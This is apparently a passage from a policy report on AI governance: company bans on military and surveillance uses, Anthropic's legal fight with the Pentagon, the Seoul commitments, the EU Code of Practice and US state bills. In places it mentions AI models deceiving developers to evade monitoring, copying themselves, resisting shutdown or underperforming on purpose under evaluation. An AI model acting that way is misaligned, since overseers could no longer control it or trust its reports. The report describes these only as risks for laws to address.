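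James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, wrote that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018, according to the Jersey Evening Post (2025). They also argued that democracies should lead in AI development, and Google sent that passage to reporters who asked about the change (Bloomberg Law, *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles*, 2025). This is a serious argument for helping democratic armies, but it better supports making an exception for democratic governments than dropping the whole list. The privacy group EPIC objected that the new wording was vague enough to allow both weapons and surveillance work (*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles*, 2025).

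Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that Google made the change weeks after President Trump's inauguration, which Pichai attended. The timing suggests a connection, but no public evidence shows that the administration asked for the change.

### OpenAI's narrower ban

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. That day the company removed the military ban in a rewrite of the policy, which it said was meant to make the text clearer. It kept a rule against using its services to harm people, with developing or using weapons as an example. After The Intercept reported the change, OpenAI said it still prohibited communications surveillance and the destruction of property, but wanted to allow national security work such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's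 research agency.

OpenAI's old ban on military use was easy to apply because it is clear whether a customer is an army. But it was too broad. Read literally, it stopped a military hospital from using the model to summarise paperwork. The new rule targets harm more directly but is harder to apply. For example, in December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones. OpenAI described the work as defensive, but a system that helps shoot down a drone is plausibly a weapon. In June 2025 OpenAI received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

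OpenAI stated more specific limits when it agreed in February 2026 to supply models for classified military systems. It said the Pentagon could not use them for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The published contract wording was less absolute, allowing "all lawful purposes" and barring the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI said the contract referred to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, which would stop the Pentagon from loosening the limit by rewriting its own policy.

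Days later, after criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the system would not be "intentionally" used for domestic surveillance of Americans, which leaves room for accidental collection. OpenAI also said it would run the models on cloud servers with its own safety systems and involve security-cleared staff. These measures could matter more than the wording because they give the supplier some way to notice a forbidden use.

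### Anthropic's two remaining limits

*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for military users permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

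In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and weapons. It argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also said that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons decisions, in which a mistake could be grave.

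The weapons limit therefore depends on a judgement about capability. Anthropic can apply it today without a test score, but better models would weaken the reason for it, and someone would then have to decide what level of reliability is enough. Progress in AI is less likely to weaken the surveillance limit, since a more capable model would only make Anthropic's worry more pressing.

The court found that both limits were purely contractual, that Anthropic could not enforce them technically, and that it could not directly see how the military used Claude. The military version recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic could not see the scores. A use ban is hard to apply when the customer's work is secret, which is a different problem from the unreliable tests that make capability thresholds hard to apply.

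Asking questions about military use could also lose a company the Pentagon's trust. An Anthropic executive commented to a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, and the Pentagon later cited the comment as a reason to distrust the company. The executive's concern is not on record, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

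### The Pentagon's response

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic replaced the policy that had contained its promise to pause training. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to the new terms. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. He also suggested he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflict, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second implies that it is essential.

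Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. CGTN (2026) reported that the government had never before publicly given a US company this designation.

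In a four-page memorandum setting out the Pentagon's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, had become hostile in the press and had sought an "approval role" in operational decisions. The last complaint came from a December 2025 meeting at which, according to Michael, Anthropic said the military could call in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it gave the Pentagon grounds to say that a company wanted to rule on operations while they were under way. A ban without exceptions would have avoided that objection.

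### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had made two designations under different laws. One relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and the other on section 4713 of title 41, according to Anthropic's brief to the appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026).

The California court temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, and the administration then removed its labels there and took other steps to let agencies and contractors keep using Claude, according to PBS. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in section 3252, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert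 a system. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a backdoor into deployed models. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

Anthropic lost the Washington case. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it upheld that designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority thought the Pentagon had good reason to worry that Anthropic would "manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing security work the department considered necessary and allowed by contract.

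A difference between the laws helps explain the split. Section 4713 covers manipulation by "any person", so the Pentagon did not need to show that Anthropic was an adversary. But the majority's reasoning creates a problem for any supplier that wants to enforce its own limits. The supplier may never learn of a breach if it relies on a contract, but it could be accused of manipulating the design if it trains its model to refuse a forbidden use. Disclosing the refusals in advance would weaken that accusation, though the customer might still reject the model.

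On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The September ruling is therefore the latest, and the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

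### Who should decide what is lawful

The government's main argument is about who holds military authority, and it applies even if Anthropic is trustworthy. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after the April ruling that this authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* describes a brief in which the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argued that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. The brief also argued that a supplier that can withhold or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it intends no sabotage.

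Much of this is persuasive. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and another company might use the same power to obstruct a policy that most voters support. A commander also needs to know before an operation whether the software will work. These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it switch. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that the government could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Lin also accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers. The argument about elected authority gives much less support to Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

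"All lawful uses" is also a standard in Kaplow's sense, so much of its meaning is left to whoever applies it. For secret programmes, the government's own lawyers will usually interpret it first, and sometimes nobody else will. Courts and Congress can correct them only if they find out. Anthropic argued that the law on surveillance had fallen behind, in which case lawful conduct could still do what the company feared. Elected legislators could settle that by updating the law, and their decision would bind every supplier.

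### Why Anthropic's ban held

| | OpenAI, 2024 | Google, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the ban | All military uses | Weapons and some surveillance | Two uses |
| Exceptions or earlier concessions | None in the text | Other military work, from the start | Most other restrictions for military users |
| Customer pressure | No known ultimatum | No known ultimatum | A deadline and threats |
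| Visibility of the decision | A policy rewrite that journalists noticed | A blog post and a changed web page | Weeks of news coverage before the deadline |
| Legal exposure | No apparent penalty for loosening | No apparent penalty for loosening | Exclusion from military work for refusing |

Anthropic refused to loosen its rules, although it faced by far the most customer pressure and legal exposure. Google and OpenAI loosened theirs without any known threat, though both stood to gain from a growing defence market. If customer pressure and legal exposure had driven these decisions, the opposite outcome would have been more likely.

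The scope of the bans explains more. OpenAI's original rule barred it from all military work, while Anthropic's two limits still let it sell the Pentagon nearly everything the Pentagon wanted. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, and it had put its annualised revenue at $14 billion that February, so losing the agreement would have cost it about 0.7 per cent of sales. The pause promise, which Anthropic dropped in the same week, could have stalled its entire business.

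Anthropic's earlier concessions may also have helped it defend its remaining restrictions, although exceptions are usually a sign of drift. Giving up weaker restrictions left it with two that it could explain in a sentence each. Schelling similarly argued that "no gas" is easier to defend than "some gas".

Public attention probably mattered as well. In the commitment model described earlier, a company keeps a rule when amending it would do the company more harm than good. Google could amend its principles with a blog post. Hegseth was trying to force Anthropic to amend its rules, but by setting a public deadline he ensured that any concession would look like surrender, which made amending them more damaging to the company. Some employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, which suggests that many of Anthropic's own staff would have objected to a concession.

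These factors do not fully explain the refusal, because the designation threatened far more than one contract. Anthropic told the appeals court that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The convictions of Anthropic's leaders must have played some part. But the company was still exchanging draft contract language with the Pentagon on 4 March, when Michael wrote that they were "very close here". An agreement might have kept both limits in name while narrowing what they covered.

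It is hard to tell from only three companies whether bans on uses last longer than limits on capability. Google kept its list for more than six and a half years, much longer than Anthropic kept its promise to pause, but for most of that time Google had little reason to remove the list. Anthropic has kept its limits on use for a shorter period, but through a much harder test.

The bans have less practical effect than their durability suggests. By September 2026, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had said in February that it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement. If it changes its mind, Anthropic's ban will keep Claude out of that work but will not stop the Pentagon from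 using another company's model.

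## The Seoul commitments and the EU Code of Practice

A ban like Anthropic's binds only one company, but sixteen AI companies made a shared promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In July 2025, experts appointed by the European Commission finished a code of practice that ties a similar promise to EU law. Both documents contain a stop condition, but each company sets its own limit.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

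Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.

The fourth of eight paragraphs in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived by AGORA, commits companies "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds. This stop condition covers training as well as release, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue.

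Signatories choose almost everything else. They may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards or the setting in which people use it. They may proceed if their own assessment puts the remaining risk below the threshold, and they consult governments "as appropriate". The text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but it doesn't assign that task to any outsider or grant outsiders the access they would need.

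Anterola and colleagues say the industry's thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit. Suppose one company sets its limit at a model that can help a novice make a known pathogen, and another sets it at a model that can design a new pathogen unaided. If both build a model with only the first capability, the first company must stop, while the second may release its model without breaking its commitment.

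Shared risk thresholds would solve the problem, and 27 countries agreed at the same summit to develop them, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two years later, Anterola and colleagues were still proposing how to construct them.

### How well the signatories have complied

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what each had published by about the end of 2025.

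| Published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| A related document | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI on its devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) combines the last two rows and counts eight companies that failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese signatories. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework by June 2026. Two other leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed.

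In the METR comparison described at the start, only six of the twenty signatories had written conditions for halting both development and deployment. Even such conditions can be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and did not make clear who could veto a decision to continue.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy tested the Seoul promise, because the new version requires a delay only in certain competitive situations. In July 2026, Anthropic still listed the policy among the ways it was meeting its Seoul commitments. It can argue that the Seoul text allows this, because companies may change their approach to any of the eight paragraphs, including the one with the stop condition, if they publish their reasons. Anthropic did publish its reasons. But if a signatory can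 rewrite the stop condition that way, the promise binds it little more than its own policy does.

### How the EU Code works

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which roughly means harm on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The Code of Practice fills in the detail, and companies can voluntarily sign it to show compliance. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) caution in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive proof that a company has obeyed the Act.

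Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign, so Meta must comply with the AI Act another way. As a signatory, Mistral must give a framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, so it may have one that the public cannot read.

A signatory first identifies the risks its model could pose. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each of these, the company defines measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The company also outlines the safeguards each tier would require and forecasts when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The forecast can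 be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

Next, the company tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, using either numbers or words such as "moderate". Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts disagree about what qualifies.

The company then compares the result with its acceptance criteria, which define how much risk it will accept. It must include a safety margin in case capability grows after the assessment, the tests missed something, or the safeguards fail. The formula given earlier covered capability growth and part of the testing error. Suppose a company will accept at most 2 per cent of dangerous requests getting through its filters, and measures 1 per cent. If tests tend to understate the rate by a third, the true figure is 1.5 per cent. If new jailbreaks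 usually double the rate before the next assessment, it will reach 3 per cent, so the company should treat today's 1 per cent as a failure. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so another company could make smaller allowances and pass.

A signatory may proceed with development, release or use only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or it can foresee that they soon will be, it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment before going further. Warnings therefore have more force than under most company frameworks, because a signatory must act once it foresees that the risks will become unacceptable.

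Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report justifying its decision. The report must cover the safety margin, the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and how the company decided to proceed. Google has not published the size of its alert buffer since 2024, but as a signatory it has to explain its margins to the AI Office.

The Code also contains ordinary warning indicators. Signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a date, an amount of computing power or a stage of training, and the results can lead to a full assessment. They report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

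CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that companies choose how much risk they will accept, but argues that fixing the criteria in advance stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. The Code only partly prevents this, because a signatory may update its framework at any time if it records how and why and sends the AI Office the new text within five business days of confirming it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, and the Code does not plainly forbid a similar change. The AI Office would at least learn of it quickly, and could object that the framework was no longer state of the art.

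### From draft to final text

When the drafters still planned to finish by May 2025, the draft asked companies to separate risks into acceptable and unacceptable tiers, according to a summary by Lexis+, a legal information service. The final text does not require a company to label any tier "unacceptable", and a company can continue at any tier if it judges its safeguards good enough. This softened the rule, because with an unacceptable tier the AI Office would have known in advance where the company meant to stop.

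The list of compulsory risks also became shorter. The second draft, from December 2024, included large-scale illegal discrimination, but the final list of four does not. Signatories must still consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other risks, but they have more freedom to conclude that none of these is systemic.

Compared with the Seoul commitments, however, the final Code is stricter on almost every point.

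| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU Code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the limit | Any threshold the company can explain | Measurable tiers based on capability, for the four compulsory risks |
| Safety margin | Not required | Required, with details for the AI Office |
| Stop condition | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | No further development, release or use until the company finds the risk acceptable |
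| Changing the rule | Public explanation | Recorded reasons, and the full text to the AI Office |
| Penalty | None | Fines if the company has also broken the AI Act |

The Seoul text is stronger in one respect, because in it companies promise to tell the public how they carry out their commitments, with exceptions for sensitive information. The fullest documents under the Code go only to the regulator.

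### A compute figure and a list of bans

The Act uses a much simpler trigger to decide which models owe these duties, its presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 training operations. Developers can estimate a model's total before they start, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of text:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

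Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text would take about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties, though it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that the 10^25 threshold covered every frontier model at the time and might change.

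Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned certain uses of AI, whatever safeguards a company adds. The banned uses include social scoring, building facial-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, and using biometric data to infer a person's race, religion or sexual orientation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

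Many of the bans have conditions. Manipulative systems are illegal only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Predicting that someone will commit a crime is illegal if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The longest set of exceptions concerns live facial recognition by police in public places. National law may allow police to use it to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; and to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start first but must ask for approval within 24 hours. If they do not get approval, they must stop and delete the data.

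These exceptions are less likely to loosen over time than a company's own waivers, because the police cannot give themselves final approval. But the Act does not apply to AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 5 would not settle a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Act prohibits some uses absolutely, but it does not ban any model for being too capable. For dangerous capabilities, the EU relies on each company's judgement under the Act and the Code.

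### What the EU can enforce

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the new powers. The AI Office can demand documents, access and evaluate models, and order companies to correct problems. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict access to a model, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

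For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the largest fine would be $300 million, the same as the gain from ignoring a five-month stop in the earlier example. If the company thought it had a one-in-three chance of paying the fine, the expected cost would be only $100 million. The power to take a model off the market is the stronger deterrent because it removes the gain.

However, the Commission enforces the Act, not the Code directly. The AI Office would find it easier to challenge a signatory that released a model after finding its risks unacceptable than one that found them acceptable by a lenient test, because in the second case it would have to show that the test was inadequate. That takes expertise, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the Commission's enforcement powers began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

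The AI Office began by sending companies formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received them. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, had already complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

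高 also reports that lawmakers changed other parts of the Act in 2026. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which include duties to manage risk, to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. They also added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the people shown, regardless of how developers manage risk.

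### How OpenAI turned the Code into its own rules

OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets the Code and California's Senate Bill 53. The Preparedness Framework remains its main policy. Anthropic likewise created a compliance document for regulators in December 2025, separate from its voluntary policy.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as severe harm, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. It does not lower the capability limits to match. The third of its three cyber risk tiers repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word.

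The Code also led OpenAI to resume covering persuasion, which it had dropped in 2025. Harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four compulsory risks, so OpenAI's new framework includes it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no tiers for this risk, arguing that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. That may be right for influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model, but the Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks and allows other criteria only for additional risks.

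The stop condition is narrower than the Code's. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk". For development, the document says only that OpenAI may approve further work when the risk is acceptable. This implies that work would otherwise stop, but the document does not explicitly require it. The document does not mark any tier as unacceptable or match specific safeguards to tiers. As under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI uses its overall judgement to decide whether a model has reached a tier. As a precaution, OpenAI says it treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out.

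Three months later, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, which corresponds to the third and highest cyber tier in the May document. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, but the May document has no higher tier. That document is only a public summary, and OpenAI may have added a fourth tier in the full version it must give the AI Office. If it has not, its framework no longer defines a point at which a more dangerous successor would need a new decision.

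OpenAI can amend the framework without outside approval. Its legal department oversees changes, and the company presents important ones to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in the EU. OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days of an important update.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, with strong enforcement. The agreement would build on companies' existing promises and hold every developer of advanced AI to the same thresholds.

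The Call left governments to set the exact lines but suggested examples. Some concern uses, such as mass surveillance, giving AI control of nuclear weapons, or deploying systems that pass themselves off as human. Others concern what a model can do, such as copying itself without permission or resisting shutdown.

Critics object that a limit nobody can verify is only a declaration. The history of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention supports them. The treaty bans biological weapons but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it. But the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas, also had no inspectors, and the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War largely observed it. Fear of retaliation helped, as did the difficulty of hiding a gas attack, which is much harder to conceal than a laboratory.

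The same distinction applies to AI. Anyone can test whether a public chatbot claims to be human. Checking compliance with a ban on models that can copy themselves would require access to the model, skilled elicitation and some assurance that it was not underperforming on purpose. A ban on AI control of nuclear weapons is clear in principle, but inspectors would need access to some of the most secret systems that states possess. The objection is therefore stronger against limits on hidden capabilities and secret military systems than against limits on conduct that the public can see.

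By early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, governments had not reached an international agreement on AI red lines. Days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The UN has a scientific panel on AI, but the General Assembly created it before the Call, and its job is to assess evidence, not to set limits. The EU's new bans on sexual content are binding, but they cover only one region and a harm that had already become common.

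## Release bans and reporting duties in US state and federal bills

The legislatures of California and New York each passed a bill forbidding companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. California's governor vetoed that state's bill in 2024, and New York replaced its ban with reporting duties in 2026. Both states now have laws based on the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. Members of Congress have proposed several ways for the federal government to stop a release, but none had become law by early December 2026.

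### California's vetoed release ban

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, along with some expensive modified versions. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have barred a developer from releasing such a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The ban also covered in-house use, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

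"Unreasonable risk" is a vague term, but a court, not the developer, would have decided what it required. The state attorney general could have sought an injunction before any harm occurred. Fines would have applied only to violations that had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. The maximum fine would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. If that computing power cost $500 million, the maximum fines would have been $50 million and $150 million.

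SB 1047 would also have made frameworks easier to check. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol with requirements objective and detailed enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. The protocol would have had to describe when the company would fully shut down a model and how the company could amend the protocol. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

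An earlier version of California's bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" of safety. Opponents said this meant proving that no possible use of a model could be catastrophic. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that the bill explicitly did not demand full certainty. Lawmakers still replaced the phrase with "reasonable care". Under that wording, a court would have looked less at how safe the model was and more at how carefully the developer had behaved, including how its protocol compared with those of its peers.

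Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, mainly because of its trigger. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and costliest models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He added that the bill ignored whether people used a model in high-risk settings. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, replied that catastrophic threats might develop quickly and called the veto a gamble with public safety. His reply appeared in a statement from the office of Sen. Scott Wiener, the bill's author.

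### From a ban to disclosure

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses the same figure of 10^26 operations but drops the minimum cost. Newsom's complaint about smaller models therefore still applies, and the legislature conceded in its findings that such models might need another law later. The main change is that crossing the threshold has milder consequences, which makes a crude threshold easier to defend. Under SB 53, the developer of a harmless model that crosses it has to do some paperwork, whereas SB 1047 would have required yearly audits and exposed the company to a lawsuit over the model's release.

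SB 53 has no release ban, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audit. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from in-house use of their models.

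SB 53 also has a narrower reporting duty. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Under SB 53 they have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and three of the four reportable kinds of incident involve actual harm. The fourth, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the narrowing of the reporting duty among the amendments to the bill.

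### When a company breaks or rewrites its framework

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. If the developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A threshold that a company set voluntarily can therefore become legally binding.

If a company's framework forbids releasing a model whose uplift reaches 20 percentage points, as in the earlier example, and the company releases one that scored 22, the attorney general would have to prove only that the company broke its own rule. SB 1047 would have required proof that the model posed an unreasonable risk.

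SB 53 doesn't authorize an order to withdraw the model, and it doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a court treated the release as a single violation, the company would pay at most $1 million. If the court counted each day separately, the fine for 150 days could reach $150 million, half of the $300 million that the company in the commitment model gained by ignoring a five-month stop.

The same company could apparently raise its threshold to 25 points and release the model on the same day, because nobody has to approve the change and the company has 30 days to publish it. The law does not specify whether the old version still binds the company until it publishes the new one.

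A company could also leave the rule alone and switch to a harder test that lowers the score to 18. SB 53 partly restricts this, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework. A company might break the law if it changed the test to get a lower score and then presented the result as reassuring. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a reasonable, sincere misjudgment of the model would not violate it.

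Breaking a promise may carry no penalty under SB 53 if the promise appears only in Anthropic's or OpenAI's main safety policy and not in the company's separate compliance framework.

### How New York's ban became a reporting duty

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still a bill. The table compares that text (New York State Senate, 2025) with the amendment that replaced it (New York State Senate, 2026).

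| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Forbidden "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban; the developer must publish a framework and comply with it |
| In-house use | Covered by the ban, except for development, evaluation and legal compliance | Developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments |
| Developers with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
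| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Any of the listed kinds that gives "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" | Mostly those that cause harm, plus deception of the developer, as in California |
| Court orders | The attorney general may seek an injunction | No provision |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

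Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. Her memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), describes "certain clarifications", including standard criteria for frameworks and a new state office to receive reports. This understates the change, since the amendment repealed the entire original article and removed its central prohibition.

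Hochul also wanted New York and California to share a "unified benchmark" while the federal government lagged. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Eight days before the signing, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome.

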